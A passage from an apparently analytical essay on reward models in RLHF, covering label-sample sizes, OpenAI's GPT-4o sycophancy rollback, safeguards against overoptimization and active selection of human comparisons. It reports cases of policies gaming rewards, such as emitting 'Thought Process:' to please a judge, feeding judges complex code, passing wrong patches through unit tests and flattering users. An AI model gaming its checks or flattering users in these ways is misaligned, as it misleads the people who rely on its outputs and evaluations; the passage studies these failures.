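n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

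where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. This gives about 9,400 answers per policy, of which about 47 would be bad under the old policy and 23 or 24 under the new one. If the lab rated only 1,000 from each, it would expect 5 bad answers and 2.5. The better policy would then look no better, or even worse, about 23% of the time.

The benefit could still be large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in spring 2025. If each received just one answer a week, halving a 0.5% failure rate would prevent 1.25 million bad answers a week.

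Now suppose the same penalty lowers the policy's average win rate against the old version from 50% to 49%. Establishing that drop statistically is even harder and takes about 19,600 comparisons. But a lab compares models on average quality for every release anyway, often with an automated judge, so it gets a win rate whether or not the number is reliable. Someone then has to explain a one-point drop, even if it is noise, but not a missed improvement in a failure rate that the lab didn't measure.

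A lab can measure failures with far fewer rated answers if it knows which prompts are likely to cause them. On prompts where the old policy fails 10% of the time and the new one 5%, it needs only about 430 rated answers from each. Labs can build such a test for known dangers, but building one is harder for failures that nobody has thought of, which are the ones an uncertainty estimate might help with. A lab could use the estimate to choose prompts for human review, although this would miss errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares.

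Researchers have the same difficulty. Dorka notes that a test of final scores doesn't show QRM's main advantage, and trained two policies to demonstrate it. One was rewarded with QRM's average, and the other with a score that gave more weight to low cut-points. The second policy ended with higher values for the lowest cut-points and about the same average. But QRM supplied both the training reward and the measurements, and nobody counted bad answers independently. The experiment therefore shows that the policy learned to raise the cut-points it was trained on, but doesn't show that users would see fewer failures.

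### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company weighed conflicting evidence before the release.

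OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model handled memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further.

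The evidence before the release was mostly good:

- Offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those of its behaviour.
- In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not on the list of things they had to check.
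- OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy in its release process.

OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update were the testers' impressions. It released the model because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

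The episode shows how a release decision can favour quantitative evidence over a qualitative warning. It does not show that uncertainty estimates would have caught the problem, and OpenAI has not said whether any of its reward signals included such estimates. An ensemble trained on thumbs-up ratings might well have had low uncertainty, because ChatGPT users give many such ratings and some users prefer agreeable answers. The ensemble would then have predicted the ratings correctly, but the ratings would have measured the wrong thing. More data of the same kind would not have helped, so this was not mainly a problem of epistemic uncertainty.

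Even if an ensemble had shown rising disagreement, someone would have had to act on it despite good test results. In April 2025 such a warning would probably have had no more influence than the testers' impressions. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is indirect and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and add an opt-in early trial. Under those rules, an uncertainty signal would be more likely to influence a release decision.

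### Who gets the credit

OpenAI's account also suggests that the way it organizes the work might discourage the use of uncertainty estimates. Its teams test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one update. GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. An uncertainty penalty tested alone, with a sound reward model, would show little benefit and perhaps a small loss. The penalty would help when another team's change damaged the reward, but the separate test would not include that change.

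People who train released models have said little in public about deadlines, who owns the reward model, or which work earns a promotion. A researcher plausibly gets more credit for a higher win rate than for preventing a failure, but this part of the explanation is mostly conjecture. The closest thing to direct testimony is the TRL maintainers' policy of weighing usage against upkeep, but they maintain public software and don't decide how a lab trains its models.

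However, labs do adopt unglamorous methods that few users will ever hear of, such as Gemma 3's merged reward models and corrections for differences between the probabilities that the generation and training programs compute.

However, those methods visibly raised win rates and made training runs steadier. Their adoption shows that a method doesn't need to be glamorous, but not that labs will adopt one whose main benefit is hard to measure.

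Safety work is a better counterexample. Meta trained a separate safety reward model for Llama 2. OpenAI runs safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, that can block a release, and it has people attack its models before major launches. Labs fund these efforts even though they target rare failures and can make a model less helpful on average. But these dangers are already known, so a team can write a test for each one and report that the model passed. An uncertainty estimate helps protect against errors nobody has identified yet, so it is hard to test for them or claim credit for preventing them.

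Labs also have strong reasons to avoid another public rollback. If a team showed that an uncertainty penalty prevented such failures with few drawbacks, its managers would have good reason to use it. Incentives therefore better explain why nobody has run the expensive test than why a lab would reject a method that had passed it.

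## The explanation from substitutes: other safeguards already do the job

A lab may also see no need for an expensive test because it already has simpler protections. It can limit how far the policy moves, stop training before quality falls, or retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. It can replace the learned score with programs that check answers, or with a judge that follows a written rubric. If engineers notice a symptom, such as answers growing longer, they can penalize it directly.

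| Safeguard | Reward errors it guards against | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Errors on answers far from the reference model's | Errors on answers close to the reference model's |
| Early stopping | Errors that the policy finds late in training | Errors it exploits from the start, and any the stopping test doesn't measure |
| Retraining on fresh answers | Gaps in the data about the policy's new answers | Raters' biases, and errors the policy finds between updates |
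| Verifiable rewards | Errors of a learned score, on tasks a program can check | Weak tests, wrong answer keys and qualities without a check |
| Judges with rubrics | Vague preferences for a style of answer | The judge's own mistakes, and faults the rubric leaves out |
| Monitoring for symptoms | Known problems, such as padding | Problems nobody thought to measure |

These safeguards address some errors that ensembles miss, such as the lists and long summaries in Eisenstein's experiments, and merging several reward models reduces their individual quirks. On this view, an uncertainty estimate would add little further protection.

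### Replacing the learned score with a check

JetBrains gives this reasoning most directly, for its coding model Mellum 2. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check the response to every training prompt, so the team never had to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". The roughly 260,000 prompts covered code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. For JetBrains's own coding tasks, the reward was the share of tests that the code passed.

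DeepSeek gives similar reasons. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, advises developers to make a task verifiable if at all possible.

Where this works, it removes the problem that uncertainty estimates address. A unit test is not trained, so it has no gaps in training data, and an ensemble of copies would never disagree.

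But not all of Mellum 2's rewards came from fixed rules. JetBrains's verification system also used a language model to grade free-form outputs.

Checks also reward only what they measure. During reinforcement learning, the version of Mellum 2 that answers without written reasoning improved from 43.1% to 66.3% on a test of multi-turn tool use, and from 29.9% to 41.7% on competition mathematics. Meanwhile, its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 8.4% to 23.1%, and the share of false premises it detected fell from 24% to 18%. None of the six training domains was about refusing harmful requests or questioning false premises, so the checks gave the model no incentive to keep doing these things. A learned reward might not have prevented either change.

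### Limiting movement or stopping early

A KL penalty limits all movement away from the reference model, including movement towards better answers. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 98% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and a worthless one 1% of the time. The reward model scores the ordinary answer 0 and each of the others 3, which is right for the excellent answer and wrong for the worthless one. The optimal policy gives each rare answer a probability of about 4% when β is 2 and about 45% when β is 0.5, and no value of β makes the excellent answer more likely than the worthless one.

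An uncertainty penalty could separate the excellent answer from the worthless one. If the reward model assigned high uncertainty only to the worthless answer and the developer lowered that answer's score by 2, then at a β of 0.5 the excellent answer would have a probability of 79% and the worthless one 1.5%. But both answers are rare, so an ensemble might assign them equally high uncertainty. Lowering both scores by 2 would leave each at about 7%, much as a stronger KL penalty would.

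Many developers no longer use the KL penalty, and JetBrains set its weight to zero for Mellum 2. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when programs compute the reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a policy to rewrite search queries, partly on scores from a language model with a rubric. They kept a KL penalty to stop the policy from gaming the rubric. A lab that has dropped the penalty can't cite it as a reason for not needing uncertainty estimates.

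Early stopping needs a measure of quality independent of the training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

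With the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or just before the end of the run, but the panel's scores peaked much earlier. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

A simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why you can't tell from the training reward when to stop training. The same record of accepted and rejected answers is consistent with a run in which correctness keeps rising and one in which it eventually falls, depending on which accepted answers are wrong.

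A lab can ask an outside panel to grade every checkpoint, but Mahmoud's team also found a signal that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when the policy couldn't see the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. The gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. *SimHack* (2026) offers a tool for predicting, before training starts, when reward hacking will set in, and neither method needs an uncertainty estimate.

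Early stopping also has limits. *AutoRule* (2025) saved a checkpoint every two steps and reports that policies trained with ordinary GRPO declined after step 52. The tests used 128 examples, so a win rate had a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to catch a collapse but not a slow decline. Stopping also ends all learning at once. If a policy has begun to pad its chat answers while its medical answers are still improving, the lab has to accept the padding or give up further improvement.

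### Retraining the reward model

Retraining tackles the cause of overoptimization more directly. A reward model can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere, so training fits it best to the kinds of answers in its data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this fit is generally no longer the best once the policy's answers change, even if the reward model was trained on unlimited comparisons of the original answers.

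Fresh human comparisons would help, but Ackermann and colleagues describe them as costly and slow to collect. They instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, that comparison gets a weight of 6. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this produced better policies than standard PPO or DPO.

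The weights become extreme for long answers. If each of an answer's 100 tokens is 5% more likely than before, the whole answer is about 130 times as likely, and a comparison of two such answers gets a weight of about 17,000. Developers can flatten the weights so that a few comparisons don't dominate, but this undoes part of the correction.

Reweighting also can't add information about kinds of answers missing from the old data. Fresh labels can, so they reduce epistemic uncertainty instead of just estimating it. But they don't remove the raters' biases, so raters who like flattery will probably like the policy's newest flattery too.

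### Penalizing symptoms

Monitoring can work well without an uncertainty estimate, as it did when JetBrains trained Mellum 2. During an early run, engineers noticed that the version meant to answer briefly had begun to reason aloud, using words such as "wait" and "hmm". They reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of these words. Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

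But correcting one bias can make another worse, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

r̃ = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

The experiment compared length-penalty weights (λ) of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each. As λ rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, a free-form test, fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. None of this happened without the length penalty.

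The likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer. With λ at 8, a ten-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.8 points, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues call this effect reward bias substitution. When the developer makes one exploitable feature less rewarding, optimization shifts to another feature correlated with it.

They also prove that benchmark scores on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out, even if the benchmark includes every answer's true quality. A correction that worked and one that moved the problem elsewhere can produce the same scores. To tell them apart, a developer has to optimize a policy against the corrected reward, then measure the quality of the policy's answers and other features, such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published mitigation papers they reviewed reported enough to confirm that a bias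 had been eliminated rather than shifted elsewhere.

This weakens the case for monitoring, but doesn't show that uncertainty estimates would do better. If every member of an ensemble favours confident answers, a length penalty could push the policy towards overconfidence without increasing disagreement among the members. An uncertainty penalty might even cause a similar substitution, moving the policy from errors the members disagree about to errors they share.

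### How policies exploit tests, judges and rubrics

Programs and judges make errors too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. Suppose a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, at random. The average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer then shrinks from 1 to

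J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

In one of the studies, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers to mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. If these errors were random, both would still push training in the right direction, but the judge more weakly.

Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. In another of the studies, a policy trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

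Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far more harmful. When researchers modified a checker to reward wrong answers that contained the keyword "python", the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. When a judge wrongly rewarded phrases that introduce reasoning, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

Developers have run into the same problem in their own training. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two of Zhipu's models, describes a pilot run of more than 500 iterations with a carelessly designed verifier. The policy learned to answer counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which fooled some language-model judges. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to approve failures. Adding a style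 check fixed this, so a lab can often repair a verifier once it has seen the exploit.

Rules are still harder to exploit than models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the rewards that policies received in training with GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The policy hacked a verifier model fine-tuned for the task, and GPT-4o's scores fell steeply towards the end of training. Training with the rule-based verifier showed no such instability. Unit tests are less secure than answer keys, though. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, that found patches known to be wrong but able to pass the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks.

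Rubrics add another source of error. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud's team took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

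The strong judge did not solve the larger problem, the rubric itself. On the medical run, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, so adding material nearly always raised the score.

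*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. This may reduce gaming of individual criteria, but it can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

An uncertainty estimate for the judge would miss similar failures. In Mahmoud's experiment, a judge could correctly find, with no uncertainty, that an answer met the rubric while the answer was getting worse.

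Replacing a reward model with a judge, however, changes the uncertainty problem without removing it. *GLM-5* (2026), a later Zhipu report, describes generative judges as harder to exploit than scalar reward models but more variable. Asking several judges helps less than expected because their errors are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

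### Using uncertainty to decide when to call a judge

A lab can use a judge and an uncertainty-aware reward model together. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a project by Georgia Tech and Amazon, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model for comparisons where its uncertainty was low and a much slower judge, DeepSeek-R1, for the rest.

The reward model reads two answers together and predicts the difference between their scores. This avoids the problem of ensemble members with different zero points, because the model never scores an answer on its own. A final layer, closely related to the Bayesian linear head, also calculates

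u = √(1 + λφ'Σφ),

where φ is a list of features computed from the pair's embedding, Σ records how little the training data constrains each combination of features, and λ is a scaling factor. The value of u is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and rises for unfamiliar ones. It is meant to track epistemic uncertainty, since a stronger judge can't do much about real disagreement among raters.

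If the uncertainty u is above a chosen threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 alone was right 92.3% of the time.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
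|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the improvement from sending every pair, while sending random pairs achieved 36%. The judge spent longer on the uncertain pairs because they were harder, but uncertainty routing was still more accurate for the same running time. In about 540 seconds, it reached 90.6% accuracy with 719 calls to the judge, whereas random routing reached 89.1% with 1,270.

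The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. An answer's advantage was its average predicted lead over the other three, so the system could replace one uncertain comparison with the judge's verdict and keep the others. At the lowest threshold, it sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge. The policy won 29.8% of its matchups on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, versus 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with the reward model alone.

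This gain is small and may partly be noise. Uncertainty routing scored 28.9% at both of the higher thresholds, which sent 6.6% and 9.0% of pairs to the judge. Random routing scored 26.5% and 27.7%, less than using no judge, even though it replaced some of the reward model's predictions with a more accurate judge's. If chance can lower a score by that much, it could also produce a gain of one or two points.

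The design also has two weak points. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly but confidently never reach the judge, so a policy can still exploit those errors. And the system treats the judge's choice of winner as nearly certain. If that means 99%, one verdict counts as a lead of 4.6 points, which could easily outweigh the other two comparisons. A policy that learned to fool the judge on unfamiliar answers would therefore gain a lot.

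Still, the RewardBench results are good evidence that an uncertainty estimate can pick out errors worth correcting. They matter most to labs that want a strong judge but can't afford to use it on every answer. A lab that already pays to run one on every answer would have to train and maintain a separate reward model to reduce that expense.

### How much training still uses learned preference scores

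The substitutes explain less about labs whose training still relies heavily on learned preference scores. JetBrains could do without a trained reward model because it was building a coding model and could choose tasks that could be checked automatically. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that developers mostly can't verify open-ended helpfulness, and that learned rewards are worth their drawbacks there.

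Even R1, DeepSeek's best-known success with verifiable rewards, used learned scores. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used only rules in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, then added neural preference rewards in the last round, which covered all kinds of tasks. DeepSeek has since dropped the scalar reward model for V4, but Zhipu kept one in GLM-5, alongside rules and generative judges, saying that each type of reward makes up for the others' weaknesses. That mixture may work well. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports no clear evidence of reward hacking in up to about 1,000 steps of instruction-following training with a similar one.

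Public reports usually list the types of reward used to train a model, but not how much of the training each one guided. The share guided by learned reward models limits how much uncertainty estimates can help. Suppose learned scores shape a model's behaviour on 20% of the prompts in a release test, and an uncertainty estimate raises its win rate on those prompts by 2 percentage points. The overall win rate would rise by only 0.4 points, and a lab would need about 25 times as many comparisons to detect that gain as to detect the 2-point gain on the affected prompts alone.

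The substitutes almost completely explain why developers don't use uncertainty-aware reward models to train coding and mathematics models. They explain less about general chatbots, because developers still need a learned model to score tone, tact and judgement. Developers increasingly use generative judges for this, so much of the remaining need is for ways to tell when a judge is wrong. But most of the estimators described earlier were built for scalar reward models.

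## The opposing case: labs are passing up large savings in human labels

Uncertainty estimates might help a lab decide which comparisons to pay people to label, whereas the safeguards in the last section only protect a policy from bad scores. This use is the strongest argument that labs are losing out by not adopting them. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a policy trained on fewer than 20,000 well-chosen comparisons matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000.

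*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) assumes that a careful comparison takes five minutes. At that pace, 180,000 fewer comparisons would save 15,000 hours, or $450,000 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the saving would be several times larger if the raters were doctors or lawyers.

### Choosing which answers to compare

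A lab usually samples two answers to a prompt and asks a rater which is better. With active selection, it samples more answers, uses an ensemble to predict the rater's choice for every possible pair, and sends the rater a pair for which the prediction is uncertain.

The average prediction can't identify a pair the members disagree on, because it is 50% both when every member predicts 50% and when half predict 5% and half predict 95%. The members must disagree for a rater's choice to be evidence about which of them are wrong.

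A poor uncertainty estimate also does less direct damage here than in a penalty against reward hacking. It may waste labels, but the labels are still real human judgements, and the faulty estimate does not enter the reward.

### Mixed early results

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced modern RLHF, already used uncertainty to choose comparisons for human labeling. The team drew ten times as many pairs of short robot and Atari clips as it needed and kept those on which its three reward models disagreed most. They called the method crude and found that it made results worse on some tasks.

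The timing of the questions mattered, because policies sometimes learned bizarre behaviour when Christiano's team collected all the feedback at the start of training. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The team also doubted that further savings in labels would be worth much, because an Atari run already cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels at the US minimum wage.

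Gleave and Irving tried the idea on language models and got a negative result. Their ensemble was made up of full copies of a language model with 417 million parameters, each with a new random final layer and its own resampling of the data. The training data held about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that people had already labelled. They used each selection rule to reveal up to 4,096 of those labels, each time choosing one comparison from 16 random ones. None of the rules, including picking the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most, did significantly better than picking at random.

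To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with choices drawn from a model trained on all the data, so that they knew the true probability behind every label. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.25 for three members and at most 0.36 for 42. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. This fits the later finding by Eisenstein's team that separate pretraining makes ensembles more useful. Gleave and Irving also noted that their test may have understated the benefit, since the rules could only choose among existing pairs, not propose new ones.

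*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction and got a large gain. For each prompt, the language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and a selection rule picked two for comparison. The ensemble was ten small networks that shared a frozen copy of Gemini Nano.

The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It picks a member of the ensemble at random and takes the answer that member scores highest, then repeats this with randomly picked members until it has a different answer, so both answers have some chance of being the best. With this rule, the team matched the result of 30,000 ordinary comparisons using about a tenth as many. Another rule, infomax, picks the pair with the most disagreement. It worked very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla's team thinks this is because infomax picks pairs for the information they provide,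 whether or not that information helps to find good answers, so it can use labels on answers already known to be poor.

These ten networks shared even more than Gleave and Irving's models did, so shared pretraining can't be the whole reason for the earlier failure. Having 100 fresh answers to choose from probably helped. However, the team simulated the raters and used the finished reward model only to pick the best of 100 answers, not to train the language model.

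### The 2026 Google DeepMind experiment

Asghari's team, which includes three of the four authors of the 2024 paper, let the language model learn as well. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The 200,000 training prompts came from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for post-training, and covered writing, coding, mathematics, summarization and other subjects. Training repeated this cycle:

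1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. The 100 members of the ensemble predict the rater's choice for every pair. For each prompt, the rater sees the pair whose predictions vary most.
3. The 64 choices update the reward model and then the ensemble.
4. The policy trains on pairs of answers that include the ones the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then does the same with 64 further prompts that need no labels.

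The ensemble affects only the second step. The policy trains on the reward model's ordinary score, with no penalty for uncertainty.

One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from fruit and vegetables was positive or negative. Choosing between the two responses with the least disagreement, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", shows little more than a preference in wording. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which answer is right.

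The team measured how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. Ordinary training needed more than 200,000 labels to reach the win rate that this method reached with 20,000. The saving in labels did not require more generated answers. By the paper's description, the method generates about 32 answers per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Ordinary training on 200,000 labels generates about 800,000, half for the raters and half for training the policy.

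### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The experiment compared four training methods, and only the last uses uncertainty.

| Method | When raters make their choices | Pair that the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | All before the policy is trained | Two answers from the starting policy |
| Periodic | In rounds of 25,600, with retraining after each | Two answers from the latest policy |
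| Online | 64 at a time | Two of 16 answers, picked at random |
| Information-directed | 64 at a time | The two of 16 answers with the most disagreement |

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed method did best. But Asghari et al. quantify only the total gain, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to uncertainty alone.

The savings from online training and from uncertainty multiply. Suppose online training without uncertainty needed 50,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Online training would then give a fourfold saving, and uncertainty a further 2.5-fold saving. If it needed 100,000, the savings would be twofold and fivefold. The split matters because a lab can train online with an ordinary reward model. The team describes both gains as enormous, and puts the savings in earlier work on active selection at two- to fivefold.

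The comparison between the online and information-directed methods mostly isolates the effect of how they pick the pair. They also differ in the shape of the reward model's final layers, but the team found that the new shape didn't help the other methods. The comparison between offline and online training is harder to interpret because the online version also trains its policy differently, using the best and worst of 16 answers instead of random pairs.

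The online version also relies on a small correction unrelated to uncertainty. If the reward model gives an answer a probability p of beating its rival, training pushes that answer up or down in proportion to p − ½. An answer with a 70% chance gets a push of +0.20 and its rival gets −0.20. Asghari's team adds a small constant to every push. A constant of 0.01 would make these +0.21 and −0.19. Without this "affirmative nudge", online training improved at first and then collapsed. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

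Offline training is also a weak baseline for a large lab. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, cite Claude and the Llama models as systems whose developers already collected feedback over several rounds. Those labs already have some of the gain from online training, so the relevant saving for them is over periodic training, and it must be smaller than tenfold.

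### Simulated raters and the thousandfold projection

A reward model, rather than people, supplied all the labels in this experiment. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and its choices varied randomly according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Asghari's team used a model much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be complex, like human preferences.

Real raters could still behave differently on the pairs that active selection sends them. In the simulation, the chance that a rater picks the lower-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. A person may also find a disputed pair harder to judge because the right choice depends on spotting a subtle error in a proof, and may guess or favour the more confident answer. Active selection could then concentrate labels on the pairs that people judge least reliably.

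The same simulated rater also judged the final policies. A method that learns the rater's preferences faster also learns its quirks faster, and both raise the method's score.

The team's best-known figure, a thousandfold saving, is a projection. It fitted the win rate after n labels to the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

with separate values of a and b for offline training and for the information-directed method. With curves of this shape, the number of offline labels needed to match n actively chosen ones grows as a power of n. The paper's two rounded comparisons, 20,000 labels against 200,000 and 1 million against 1 billion, imply a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

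The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so a projection to a billion labels goes 5,000 times beyond its data. A lab that never planned to buy a billion labels also wouldn't save 999 million by buying a million. If the projection held, a million chosen labels could produce a policy that offline training could never affordably match.

### Other tests of active selection

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on a larger scale than the earlier work described here. Thirty open models answered each prompt, and an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model estimated the uncertainty. A language model did the labelling. The team used each set of chosen pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, an ordinary reward model. The table shows the policy's gain in average test score and the reward model's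 gain in RewardBench 2 score. The team treats differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers labelled per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
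| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always one large and one small Qwen model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For training policies, the two rules from the 2024 Google paper did worse than choosing pairs at random. Double Thompson sampling finds two strong answers, and Melikidze's team argues that DPO learns little from a pair with no clear loser. The team's own two rules are meant to select pairs with a wide gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the answer that one randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest with the answer that another scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap possible within the uncertainty intervals. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000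 pairs to match the full dataset.

Uncertainty may explain little of the gain for policies. The last rule in the table always treats the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It uses no labels and no uncertainty estimate, yet it produced the best policy. But it produced a poor reward model and did badly with two alternatives to DPO, while the uncertainty-based rules worked well in all these settings.

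These results also suggest why infomax failed here but worked for Asghari's team. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs that the rater labels, so each pair has to be both informative to label and good training data for the policy. Asghari's team used the disputed pairs to improve a reward model, then used that model to pick clearer pairs for the policy. Active selection may therefore need the separate reward model that many developers have dropped.

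In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most direct negative result. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using reward models and GPT-5 models as raters, and found no consistent improvement from active selection over random choice. When GPT-5-mini labelled and judged answers for harmlessness, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 85% of comparisons with its starting version after training on random pairs, but only 66% after training on actively selected ones.

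This is weaker evidence against uncertainty-aware reward models than it looks, because the experiment didn't use an ensemble. Its selection rule picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the widest gap between implicit rewards, which doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward itself.

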